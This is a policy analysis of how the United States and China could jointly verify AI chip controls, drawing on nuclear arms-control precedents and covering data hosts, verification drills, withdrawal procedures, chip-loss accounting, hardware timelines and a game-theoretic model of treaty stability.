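| Conversion | Who owned the asset | What they shared first | Who gained access | What stayed national | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic network | Governments and research institutes | Lists of signals, mostly from earthquakes | Every signatory | Other sensors, and the verdict on compliance | 24 years, 1976–2000 |
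| Satellites under the SALT and START treaties | The two superpowers | A promise not to interfere | The other superpower, to bases and missile-test data | The satellite images | 22 years, 1972–1994 |
| Open Skies flights | Members' governments | Aerial photographs | Every member | Satellites | 10 years from signature to entry into force |
| Trilateral Initiative on surplus plutonium | The United States and Russia | Demonstrations of equipment | Nobody | The plutonium's secret properties | Six years, then abandoned |
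| Reactor inspections | The United States, as supplier | The job of inspecting | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The right to resume inspections | Most of the 1960s |

In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements, signed in 1972, each superpower promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide weapons from them. The two sides pooled no data. On-site inspections came later, first for intermediate-range missiles and then for long-range ones under the START treaty, which took effect in 1994. START also required both sides to hand over data from missile tests. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found the same pattern across nuclear arms control, where each of the strongest verification systems grew out of a weaker one.

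A similar promise could be an easy first step for chips. The two governments could agree not to jam or delay each other's timing signals, and not to disguise the cooling equipment that makes large data centres visible from space. The agreement should name the methods it protects. SIPRI points out that treaties left "national technical means" vague, which made room for new technology but also let a state deny protection to any method it did not consider legitimate. A government is unlikely to accept hacking into its data centres as legitimate, for example.

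Open Skies went further by letting members fly over one another's territory. President Eisenhower proposed this in 1955, and the Soviet Union rejected it. A later version, signed in 1992, allowed unarmed flights with sensors that the host could inspect beforehand. Host officials flew along, and any member could obtain the pictures. The United States had better pictures from its satellites, so the treaty was worth most to allies without such satellites. The United States left in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over places such as Kaliningrad. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their data to the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. A pool of chip data would need a rule on what members may tell outsiders, including former members.

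The Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002 dealt with information far more sensitive than earthquake records. The United States and Russia wanted the IAEA to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons stayed out of new ones, without learning anything about weapon design. Engineers developed an "information barrier", which measured a sealed container and displayed only whether it met agreed criteria. The parties worked out the equipment and a model agreement in some detail but never used either. Most proposals for checking training runs also rely on getting a yes-or-no answer about something secret. Successfully demonstrating one would therefore be welcome but wouldn't show that governments were willing to use it.

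The closest match to a chip security mandate is the transfer of reactor inspections in the 1960s. Under its Atoms for Peace programme, the United States had supplied reactors and fuel to dozens of countries and sent its own inspectors to make sure nobody used them for weapons. From 1963, starting with Japan, it signed three-way agreements that handed these inspections to the IAEA, while it remained the supplier. The agreements usually suspended the American right to inspect rather than cancelling it, so the United States could resume inspections if the agency stopped. In the same period, it voluntarily opened a few of its own civilian reactors to IAEA inspection, including a power station in Massachusetts.

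### Do the same conditions hold for chips?

Countries could join the seismic network and keep their own instruments, and each had something to contribute. With AI chips, Nvidia collects most of the data, and China would begin mainly as a subject of monitoring. Beijing would be in a stronger position if it had its own landmark servers and records of Huawei's chips, so a shared monitoring system could require a Chinese national one, which American officials might regard as a threat.

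Sharing was also easier because the first data was harmless and had other uses. Vienna's recordings now support tsunami warnings and research on whales. Chip data has fewer such uses, and a list of data-centre locations could become a target list in a war. States could start by sharing signals between their own landmark servers, which reveal nothing about any customer but would show how reliable the timing method is. They could then share results from volunteer sites, and reserve detailed records for specific disputes, as the seismologists did with Level II.

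Chips are much harder to monitor jointly than explosions, which shake the ground under every country's instruments whether or not the country responsible cooperates. A chip report comes from a single device that its owner can switch off. Landmark servers run by several states would partly cross-check a chip's location, but they can't independently measure what it is computing. Satellites and power meters could help monitor large sites, but for small ones, pooling the data would add little if the original report was false.

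The United States and China would have to negotiate reciprocity from scratch. SIPRI describes the old Soviet position that verifying military activity without disarmament was "tantamount to espionage". The United States held that promises to disarm meant nothing without adequate control. The Soviet objection would apply fairly well to the Chip Security Act, because the act would check foreign chips without limiting anything in the United States. China may want at least a modest limit on both countries before it supplies data about its own chips.

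The hardest condition to meet is that the monitor should not control the evidence, and even the reactor precedent is only partly reassuring on this. An IAEA inspector could weigh American uranium on the agency's own scales, but a neutral body that took over chip inspections would still rely on reports from Nvidia's firmware. It would also need independent instruments or shared keys.

More hopefully, once several countries were exporting reactors, each had a reason to want a common inspector, because otherwise a competitor could win customers by requiring fewer checks. If Huawei began to export AI chips in large numbers, the United States and China would both be suppliers with the same concern.

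Time is also a problem, since 24 years would span about six four-year generations of chips. Baker recommends building an incomplete system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly when governments become willing. He notes that the strongest nuclear systems have had no known major failures, but they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. The IAEA's older, weaker safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments substantially strengthened them only after Iraq had come close to a bomb. If governments waited for a comparable scare before strengthening a chip regime, they might not get another chance to fix it.

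### Who could host the data?

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. This gives governments a chance to discuss a host, though the framework could easily consist of principles and reports without providing access to any data centre. The judgements in this table are rough.

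| Possible host | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Long experience of inspecting sensitive sites | Its statute covers nuclear energy, and amending it is very slow |
| New UN agency | Broad legitimacy | Years of negotiation among countries with very different stakes |
| International Telecommunication Union | Governments and companies already meet there | It has no inspectors, and American companies are wary of it |
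| US–China commission | Speed, and few people who see secrets | No neutral party to settle disputes |
| Preparatory commission like the CTBTO | It can collect data before a treaty takes effect | It may remain provisional for decades |

The IAEA would be useful as an adviser and a source of trained inspectors, but making it responsible for verifying AI chips would distract it from nuclear work and could bring nuclear disputes into AI negotiations. In a UN body open to all countries, most members would have few advanced chips, and each member with access to detailed data would be another place from which it could leak.

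The host also needs the support of the great powers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution*, France tried from the 1970s to provide international organisations with good satellite imagery, but the idea made no progress without American and Soviet support. The test-ban treaty met a related obstacle in 1996, when India blocked consensus in Geneva and supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the treaty, but India still hasn't signed it.

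A small preparatory commission seems the best choice. The United States, China and perhaps a few other chip-producing or neutral states could found it, and the UN could endorse it under whatever framework follows from Guterres's call. It should differ from the test-ban model in one respect, by starting inspections along with data collection, at least at an agreed group of sites, instead of waiting for 44 ratifications. The test-ban commission in Vienna can do useful work without inspections because seismic waves carry evidence of a test across borders, but a chip that stops replying leaves no such evidence.

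The commission could limit some data to certain members. The Arms Control Association explains that international bodies already treat data in different ways. The IAEA publishes information about reactors, the test-ban organization in Vienna shares its recordings with members, and some declarations remain closely guarded. A chip commission could publish national totals, share the results of checks with all members, and let only American, Chinese and a few neutral analysts examine the raw records in a secure room. Both governments would need access to the raw records, because if they had only the commission's summary, they would be arguing about evidence they hadn't seen, as scientists did over a recording in 1957.

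Money should be a smaller problem than access. The CTBTO has nearly 300 staff and costs about $130 million a year. The same budget would come to about $6.50 for each of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips. Charging a fee on each new chip would also protect the commission from the disputes over national contributions that the CTBTO now faces. However, the two largest suppliers would then pay most of the fees and might expect special treatment in return.

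## Testing for shared control and planning for withdrawal

A commission with international staff and a neutral address could still leave one government in control of the checks. The United States might hold the only firmware key, for example, or China might decide which failures the commission hears about. An evaluator can find out by asking five questions about each government, and then having it try:

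1. Can it forge a result?
2. Can it hide a result?
3. Can it read what others cannot?
4. Can it disable another state's chips?
5. Can it change the rules alone?

### Evidence and drills

To test for forgery, the evaluator sets up a chip that is breaking the rules and asks each government to produce a report that it complies. Each team may use any key, factory, vendor or server that its government can legally command. If the other side's verifier accepts the false report, the regime has failed. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a government could hold back its best method, so the evaluator also needs a list of every key, who holds it, and which courts or agencies can give that holder orders.

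It is easier to measure whether a state hides failures. A neutral team alters or unplugs some chips in both countries without warning the operators, then checks whether every government hears about each failure by the deadline. If a state suppresses 10% of failures, 30 planted ones will expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. The planted failures have to look real, or the state could report them and hide the others. This drill can't detect chips missing from the register.

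To test access to data, the evaluator compares hashes of the records that each government received on the same day. This reveals whether a member gets less than it should, but not whether it secretly gets more. Planting a fictitious data centre in the records might expose secret access if someone outside the secure room mentions it. A good intelligence service wouldn't mention it, so the evaluator also has to check whether any company holding the data must give it to its own government on demand.

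To find out whether one state can disable another's chips, the evaluator should test what happens when that state stops supplying anything to them. A chip's owner can block any incoming order to stop, so Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable way to disable a chip is to decline to renew its permission to run. In the drill, each government in turn withholds everything it normally supplies to a test rack, including licences, firmware signatures and landmark replies, and the rack should keep running after the old ones have expired.

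Control over landmark servers is easy to overlook. If a chip restricts itself when it can't confirm its location, whoever runs the server can shut it down by ignoring its requests. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could send these requests anonymously or trust servers run by several states. They acknowledge that a server could still refuse anonymous requests, so trusting several states' servers is probably the better protection.

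In the drill for rule changes, each government first signs a harmless update alone, which the chips should reject. Then the full group signs it, and the chips should accept it. The drill can't test rules that are outside the chip, such as the definition of a covered chip or the right to waive a requirement, so the evaluator has to read the law for those.

### A scorecard for three cases

The scorecard applies these questions to the Chip Security Act, as drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives amendment of June 2026, and to two kinds of flexHEG agreement that Aarne and Petrie describe. In a verification agreement, chips only report whether their users have complied, while in an enforced-rules agreement, they block forbidden computation. Nobody has built a system for either, so the scores for both assume that the hardware and factory checks work as planned.

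| Can one state alone... | Chip Security Act | flexHEG verification | flexHEG enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a result? | Yes, the US could, through a vendor or a company's statement | No, unless it defeats the enclosure | No, unless it defeats the enclosure |
| Hide a result? | Yes, because only Commerce has to receive results | It can refuse to report, but others notice | A secret bypass could stay hidden |
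| Read what others cannot? | Yes, Commerce may keep the record | No, if all parties receive the same reports | No, and chips need to report less |
| Disable another's chips? | The Act requires no such function but does not forbid one | No, if chips need no licences or forced updates | Possibly, if one state can block renewals |
| Change the rules alone? | Yes, Commerce can vary or waive them | No, but it can stop complying | No, unless it finds a bypass |

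The Act scores badly because it was meant to be a national enforcement tool, which one government should control. Its scores would matter only if Washington presented the system to Beijing as shared.

### Reporting compliance or enforcing it

A state can leave a verification agreement suddenly. Its chips have no built-in limits, so it can stop reporting and start a forbidden training run the same day. The other side can respond just as quickly. If the chips themselves enforce the rules, a departing state's existing chips remain restricted, and it has to manufacture ungoverned ones to get around the limits, which gives the others time to react.

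A secret breach has the opposite effect. Suppose country A starts cheating on March 1. Under a verification agreement, country B notices a mismatch after a week, abandons the limits and is one week behind. Under enforced rules, A uses a firmware flaw to unlock its chips while they still appear to comply. B doesn't notice until June 1. A then refuses to sign an update that would unlock B's chips, and B's engineers need until September 1 to break the locks on their own chips, which leaves B six months behind.

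Aarne and Petrie think that verification agreements would probably be more stable, because a cheater would gain a smaller lead. The exception is a world where breaking the rules for a few hours could be decisive, which they did not consider plausible in 2025. Their conclusion depends on frequent checks, because with quarterly reports the one-week lead in the example could easily become three months.

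If the verification agreement collapsed, both countries would have huge numbers of unrestricted chips ready for the work it had prohibited, and the race that followed could be faster than the one they had stopped.

Enforcement also needs tougher hardware. Wiping a chip's keys when it is opened is enough to stop false reports, but guaranteeing what a chip will do in future requires permanently disabling it if it is opened, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes. A false tamper alarm would then destroy an expensive chip.

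Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise in which each owner locks its own chips into a set of rules for a fixed time and can't undo the lock early. If both countries committed for six months and promised to renew two months before expiry, a missed renewal would give two months' warning. They could start with a small share of their chips and take turns adding more, so that neither had to commit all its chips before the other did. A firmware flaw could still free one side early, but the other would remain bound for six months at most.

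### Withdrawal, from notice to the last chip

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty with a withdrawal procedure. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to developing AI far more capable than humans. Their terms are therefore stricter than most governments would want, but they cover most of the decisions any agreement would face.

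A state could leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days. A long notice period lets inspections continue while the other parties prepare. They also need a plan in case a government that wanted to leave sooner stopped cooperating on the first day.

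The states need to plan for key removal before any of them considers leaving. If new firmware requires every approver's signature, the remaining states can't remove a departing state's key without its help, and that state could block repairs to their chips for years. All the approvers could sign a removal update when they join and deposit it with neutral custodians, who would release it only after a formal notice of withdrawal. The departing state would need a matching update that removes the others' keys from its own chips. Both updates would be targets for theft. Under enforced rules, the departing state's update would also free its chips from the limits, so the custodians should hold it until the notice period ends.

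Data is harder to divide. The departing state would stop receiving reports but would keep what it had already learned, and Russia's exit from Open Skies shows that access to data after a departure can cause a dispute. Keeping the raw records in one secure room limits what a departing state can take with it. The commission should also preserve its sealed logs, because an old violation may be discovered only after the state has left.

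Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to hand over its existing large clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable, under outside supervision. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the precedents they found. They count a cluster as large if it exceeds the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a departing state would lose many university clusters as well as its frontier data centres. To make the threat of losing this hardware credible, they suggest that the United States and China could install mutual kill switches, require licences from several states, or put important data centres in third countries.

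Neither government seems likely to sign this agreement unless it is already convinced that superintelligence would be a catastrophe. Under a narrower agreement, a state that withdrew could keep the chips it made or bought independently and lose only those it received in exchange for verification. An operating licence would make that possible if the state could not bypass the lock. Hospitals and other essential users should get a longer transition.

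The remaining parties could stop deliveries, suspend their own limits or carry on without the departing state. Scher and colleagues would also let them respond with sanctions, cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes if credible evidence showed that a former member was trying to build superintelligence. They cite the UN sanctions on North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before testing a nuclear weapon in 2006, but those sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. Strikes on American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war, so the right to match the other side's departure is probably a more credible deterrent between the United States and China.

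### Chips reported lost

A government could move chips to a secret site and claim they were lost in a fire or in transit. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem" and point out that the excuse works only if chips go missing fairly often. Chips do go missing that often now, if the smuggling estimate Tavenner cites is roughly right.

Suppose a state has a million registered chips and normally loses 0.1% of them a year. If it hid another 1,000 and reported them as lost, its reported losses would double. If it normally lost 2%, the same 1,000 would raise the total from 20,000 to 21,000, and the increase might go unnoticed. Ordinary export enforcement therefore helps a later treaty by making real losses rarer.

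How much 1,000 missing chips matter depends on the limit they could break. An H100 running at about 40% of its top speed performs roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so

days to reach the limit = limit ÷ (number of chips × 3.5 × 10¹⁹).

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 H100s could reach in about 29 days. The same chips would need nearly eight years to reach a limit of 10²⁶, so each lost chip matters more under the stricter limit.

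If the chips need licences, a missing chip will stop working when its licence expires, but the other side needs to know that nobody has secretly renewed it. Petrie and colleagues note that a holder can easily prove that a licence exists by showing it, but proving that none exists is harder. Chips could accept only licences that appear in a public log, so that other states can check the log for the missing chip's number. In a verification agreement without licences, the parties could assume that missing chips are in use and deduct them from the state's computing allowance.

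### Refused inspections and disputed alarms

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. Officials may watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles that leave. Both the inspected state and the requesting state must approve the team. Each country can face up to 20 inspections a year.

The draft's Executive Council must decide by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so as worded either could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. An AI agreement between two states could let each order a fixed number of inspections without the other's consent.

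For other disputes, the draft gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That is quick for diplomacy, but 10,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in three days, before the explanation is due. A gateway that stores hashes of the traffic would at least preserve the evidence. At very large sites, the accused state might also have to pause the suspicious job until it had answered.

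The ladder below is illustrative, and assumes a verification agreement with a limit high enough that a week's delay is tolerable.

| Time since the alarm | If this happens | The parties do this |
|---|---|---|
| 0–36 hours | A report is missing or does not match | The operator preserves its logs and repeats the check in front of both sides |
| By day 5 | The repeat fails, or the explanation is unconvincing | A joint team visits the site |
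| By day 7 | The state refuses access | The other side counts every chip there as breaking the rules and stops any chip deliveries |
| By day 14 | Access is still refused | The other side may free an equal amount of its own computing from the limits |
| By day 30 | Inspectors confirm a large violation, or the refusal continues | The other side may leave with 30 days' notice instead of 12 months |

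A government may refuse an inspection to protect military secrets at the site, so a refusal does not prove cheating. The government could instead offer a partial visit or let inspectors measure the power supply from outside. A response that matches the number of chips in dispute stops one bad site from ending the whole agreement.

The parties also need a way to de-escalate. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a time. They warn that finding one secret data centre would make everyone suspect there were more, so inspecting that site alone would not be enough.

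### Protecting users from the governments in charge

Two governments that trusted each other's signatures could still agree to use the system against others. They might slow the chips of a third country or a domestic critic, or block models whose political outputs they disliked.

Aarne and Petrie would limit the agreement to genuine threats to international security and have governments write that limit into national law or even constitutions. Chips that enforce rules would go only into specialised AI hardware, never into phones or other personal communication devices, and they think gaming chips could probably be exempt too. A range of states would have to sign each rule change. For operating licences, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so a user's chips would be disabled only if all of those states refused to sign. This protects users well,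 but it would let an ally of a cheating state keep that state's chips running.

They are less worried about verification agreements, because a chip's owner knows what the chip is reporting and can refuse. This protects a government from its rival much better than it protects a company from its own government, which can make refusal a crime.

The strongest safeguard would be a baseline ruleset, which defines the computations a chip always allows, even after its licence or firmware has expired. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. It could allow any work on a small cluster, or particular programs that the authorities had permanently approved, such as a well-tested model with its safeguards in place. Most chips that only run existing models might then never need a licence.

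A baseline would also make expiry much less dangerous, because a state that blocked renewals could no longer shut down a rival's hospitals or banks. It wouldn't completely satisfy a major power, since blocked renewals would still stop that power from developing frontier models.

The authors call baselines technically very challenging, and expect that early flexHEG devices might have to do without one. A baseline's rules are meant to be permanent and nobody can force an owner to replace them, so any mistake in them is permanent too. Suppose the baseline allows clusters of 16 H100s. One such cluster would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If a flaw let an owner secretly connect 100 of these clusters, they would get there in 18 days, and no later update could reliably fix the flaw. Permanently approving a model carries a similar risk, because people may discover its dangers only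 after years of use.

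## Choosing the order of the steps

A mistake in a permanent baseline ruleset would last as long as the chips that carry it. Some much earlier choices, such as which keys a factory burns into a chip, are just as hard to undo. Companies and governments will make those choices years before anyone knows whether a treaty with a rival is possible, so the order of the steps matters a great deal.

The steps could plausibly come in at least four orders. The United States could build a system with its allies and invite China later. Engineers could write an open specification before any government requires checks. The United States and China could make an early deal over chips. Or they could go straight to a treaty, without an export mandate first.

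### What is ready to use

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. The ratings use technology readiness levels, a common engineering scale from 1 (a concept) to 9 (a system in regular use).

| Readiness | Levels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 7–9 | Physical inspection, power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records |
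| Near-term | 4–6 | Location checks in software, a chip register, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | 2–3 | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, flexHEG reports, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that cannot start until several parties have signed for them |

A national mandate can start almost entirely with the top two rows. A treaty that limits training runs would depend heavily on the lower two, and Ansari found no prototype for shared control of training runs.

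The ratings are cautious because Ansari chose the lower one whenever published sources disagreed. They are also slightly out of date, since Nvidia now estimates location across a large fleet, which probably moves software checks up a row. But physical inspection was already in the top row, so a treaty could start with it while engineers worked on the chips.

### Four ways to begin

**Allies first** is the order Congress is closest to choosing. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had agreed by early December to put all three chip bills into the defence bill. In that account, the MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment. Negotiators had softened the servicing rules, but ASML would still need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

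This order can lead to a mutual regime only if allies adopt checks they are willing to defend as their own and, while China still wants what they sell, publish terms on which it could join. The order tends to close off Chinese influence over the design, because every chip allies build in the meantime will follow their standard and carry their vendors' keys. The first warning could come as soon as the 150 days end, which would be May 30, 2027 if the law took effect on December 31, 2026. If the Netherlands and Japan had by then acted only to avoid American penalties, Beijing would have little reason to see the group as more than an American project.

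**Specification first** keeps the most options open, because a document doesn't commit anyone to a hardware design. It requires that Chinese chip designers can legally take part and that chipmakers have some reason to finish the specification without a legal mandate. Its main drawback is that it takes time. An early warning sign would be that no Chinese chip designer comes to the first technical meeting, which would mean the group is writing an allied specification, whatever its charter says. A later one would be a year without a draft that two unrelated companies had managed to implement.

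**An early bargain** depends on Beijing wanting American chips more than it fears relying on them, and on Washington being free to sell them. Washington may soon lose that freedom. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would ban the sale to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. On the same assumed start date, the ban would last until at least the end of June 2028. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

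If the two governments reached a bargain, the United States would use up its best inducement and could not take back what it had delivered. The bargain would be in trouble as soon as Chinese customs held back the first small batch or either government postponed the first joint visit. It is discouraging that Beijing held back most of the H200s in 2026, but nobody was then offering China a look inside American data centres in return.

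**A direct treaty** is the most ambitious order, and Scher and colleagues published a draft of one in November 2025. Under the draft, a US–China Executive Council could later admit other states with power over AI, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would stop a company from repeating even the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

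Verification would go roughly like this:

1. Police and intelligence agencies find the existing chips, using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.
2. Owners move any large group of chips into monitored facilities.
3. Inspectors get continuing physical access to those facilities.
4. Engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which allow more kinds of safe use with fewer inspections.
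5. Members use export controls to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from states that stay outside.

This nearly reverses the American order. A group that included China would apply export controls to countries outside it, and on-chip technology would be introduced after the agreement. Scher and colleagues think remote checks are too weak to come first, partly because an owner whose chips nobody has found can decline to update their firmware. They also reject voluntary registration, since each government would assume the other was hiding chips.

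Scher and colleagues say the political will for this does not exist, so they suggest a staged version that begins with confidence-building and transparency. Other countries would also have to join fairly quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

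Going straight to a treaty leaves chip design open, but it gives up the practice that a few years of export enforcement would provide. It would also start without the register that a mandate could create, and step 1 badly needs one. The earliest sign of failure would be the two governments failing to complete even a trivial exchange, such as each naming one data centre for the other to visit.

### A timetable from the end of 2026

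If the Chip Security Act became law on December 31, 2026, with the one-year deadline in its recent versions, Commerce would have to issue its first rule by the end of 2027. Software and inspections could satisfy that rule, so the deadline is realistic.

Hardware would take much longer. Ansari reports an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering fully, and another four years to get it into enough of the chips in use. If the companies began in January 2027, a design would be ready between July 2028 and January 2031, and enough chips would carry it between July 2032 and January 2035. Waiting for the first rule would add a year to all these dates. Waiting for a treaty signed in January 2030 would delay wide use to between mid-2035 and the start of 2038.

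The next table uses the January 2027 start and assumes that designers freeze the circuits when development ends. In practice, they would have to freeze them some months earlier, because a factory needs time to make and test the first chips.

| Hardware choice | Last moment to change it | What is still possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the chip has spare key slots and can revoke its vendor's key | Between July 2028 and January 2031 | Monitoring that generation from outside |
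| Which signature algorithms the permanent start-up code accepts | The same | Stronger checks on later firmware, which a forger of the first signature could bypass |
| Whether the chip has protected counters for its operations | The same | Weaker counters that firmware can alter |
| Which public keys go into the slots | When the factory programs each chip | A signed update, if a slot is free |
| Whether the device has a tamper-protected enclosure | Final assembly | Seals around the rack or the room |
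| What the firmware reports | No fixed limit | Further signed updates |

The June amendment would require Commerce to complete the first review of its mechanisms by the end of 2028. That deadline is five months after chipmakers on the fast schedule would have settled the top three rows. The 210-day study, which would be due at the end of July 2027, is therefore the best official opportunity to ask for spare key slots. The amendment doesn't require or forbid the Secretary to consider them.

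Even if annual Chinese output never rose above the 390,000 H200 equivalents that the Center for a New American Security expected for 2026, Chinese factories would make 2.1 million more by July 2032 and 3.1 million by January 2035. An American export mandate would cover none of them. So by the time secure American chips were common, a limit on training would also depend on Huawei or another Chinese vendor having built chips with equivalent security.

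How far China is from self-sufficiency is disputed. Ansari cites one assessment that it is "years if not decades away" and another that recent Chinese chips are approaching parity with Western designs. Ansari uses them to warn that governments can impose hardware rules only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and that the hardware may not be ready before that period ends. Both assessments are compatible with this warning.

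Forecasts about AI are a bigger problem for the timetable. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Rehman complains that some of the Act's deadlines are longer than the time Rehman expects to have.

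If these forecasts are even roughly right, new chips will come too late for the first agreement, which would have to rely on inspectors, a register and gateways at data centres. Delaying the first agreement until the chips are ready would be a bad mistake. The chips are still worth developing, because a long agreement would need them and forecasts of this kind could easily be wrong by several years.

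Delay also makes the inspectors' job harder. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. Over the five and a half years from January 2027 to July 2032, that would be a reduction by a factor of 3⁵·⁵, or about 420. A model that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would take about 2.4 × 10²³ at the end, and a far smaller cluster could train it. The trend may slow down, but if it doesn't, a regime designed around today's largest data centres would miss these smaller clusters.

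### Would either side keep the agreement, or join it?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers to ask when an agreement would hold. Each power either complies or secretly breaks the rules. Once one catches the other cheating, both drop the limits and race. The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If it is 2, winning is worth twice as much as cooperating.
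- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a power wins the race, assuming that it was the first to break the agreement and that no catastrophe occurs.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating therefore pays less than complying, and cooperation holds, as long as

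U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

The main example sets U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. Cooperation then holds if P(W|D) is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74, so a government would need nearly three-to-one odds of winning before cheating looked worthwhile. If U(W) is 2, the limit falls to 0.56, only just above the roughly even chance a cheater would have even if it were detected instantly.

Aarne and Petrie also give a level of P(doom) above which cooperation holds however good the cheater's chances are. They put it at 1 ÷ U(W), but this is a slip. If the cheater is certain to win, P(W|D) is 1 and the condition becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, so the correct threshold is

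P(doom) > 1 − 1 ÷ U(W).

The two formulas agree only when U(W) is exactly 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% and the published one is 67%, so cooperation is safer than the published formula suggests. When U(W) is 3, the correct threshold is 67%, but the published one is only 33%. A government that valued winning at 3 and put P(doom) at 40% would expect 1.8 from cheating if it were sure to win, yet the agreement would wrongly count as stable under the published threshold. The 0.74 limit is unaffected.

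A head start can make racing more attractive than joining an agreement. Suppose the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning without one. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, racing is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the 1 it would get from cooperating, so it stays out. They are right that a leader in this position might still join given other plausible values. The United States would have to put P(doom) above about 17%, or China would have to offer concessions that made cooperation worth at least 8% more to the United States. China could probably offer that much and still do better than by racing, which would be worth only 0.27 to it.

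Building the strongest possible lead before negotiating could prevent the negotiation from ever happening. If export controls raised the American chance of winning from 70% to 80%, the value of racing would rise from 0.945 to 1.08, and the United States would lose its reason to join an agreement. It might become interested again if its lead later shrank, but by then both countries would own millions of chips designed without considering the other country.

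The payoffs are somewhat doubtful. Most governments would rather lose a race than be destroyed, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit in the main example drops from 0.74 to 0.61. They chose 1.5 for U(W) as a compromise between states content with what they have, for which it would be near 1, and states that value every extra resource equally, for which it could be anywhere from 2 to 10. That range is very wide, and with P(doom) at 0.1, an agreement fails even if violations are detected instantly once U(W) passes about 2.2.

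The figure for P(doom) has a different weakness. It comes partly from a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% or more. But stability depends on what the two governments believe, which may be quite different.

The condition also assumes that each side is sure the other is complying. Let q be the chance that the rival is about to cheat first, and suppose that whoever cheats first has a 70% chance of winning. In the main example, cheating now is worth 0.945. Complying is worth 1 if the rival complies and 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.405 if it doesn't, so complying is better only when

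(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.405 > 0.945.

That requires q to be below about 9%. Even modest suspicion would wreck an agreement that is stable under the basic condition. But if detection were so fast that the first cheater had only an even chance, cheating would be worth 0.675, and complying would be worth at least as much, however suspicious a government was. On this view, quick detection is more valuable than thorough detection, and a first agreement should favour checks that produce results within days.

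### What is a mandate for?

Many people support the Chip Security Act only to keep chips from China, and have no interest in sharing it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Faisal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at the same hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

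The case for denial alone is stronger than advocates of mutual verification sometimes admit. Denial addresses a problem that certainly exists, it needs no Chinese consent, and a tool that answers to one government is simpler to run. If there is never a treaty, every compromise made for the sake of one will have been wasted. But denial gets weaker as Chinese factories improve, and pressing it too hard may speed up that improvement. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by accelerating the rival's own innovation. Denial also does nothing about the risk that an American system causes a catastrophe. Spare key slots and neutral wording in a rule would hardly weaken enforcement, so someone who cares only about smuggling should be able to accept them as insurance.

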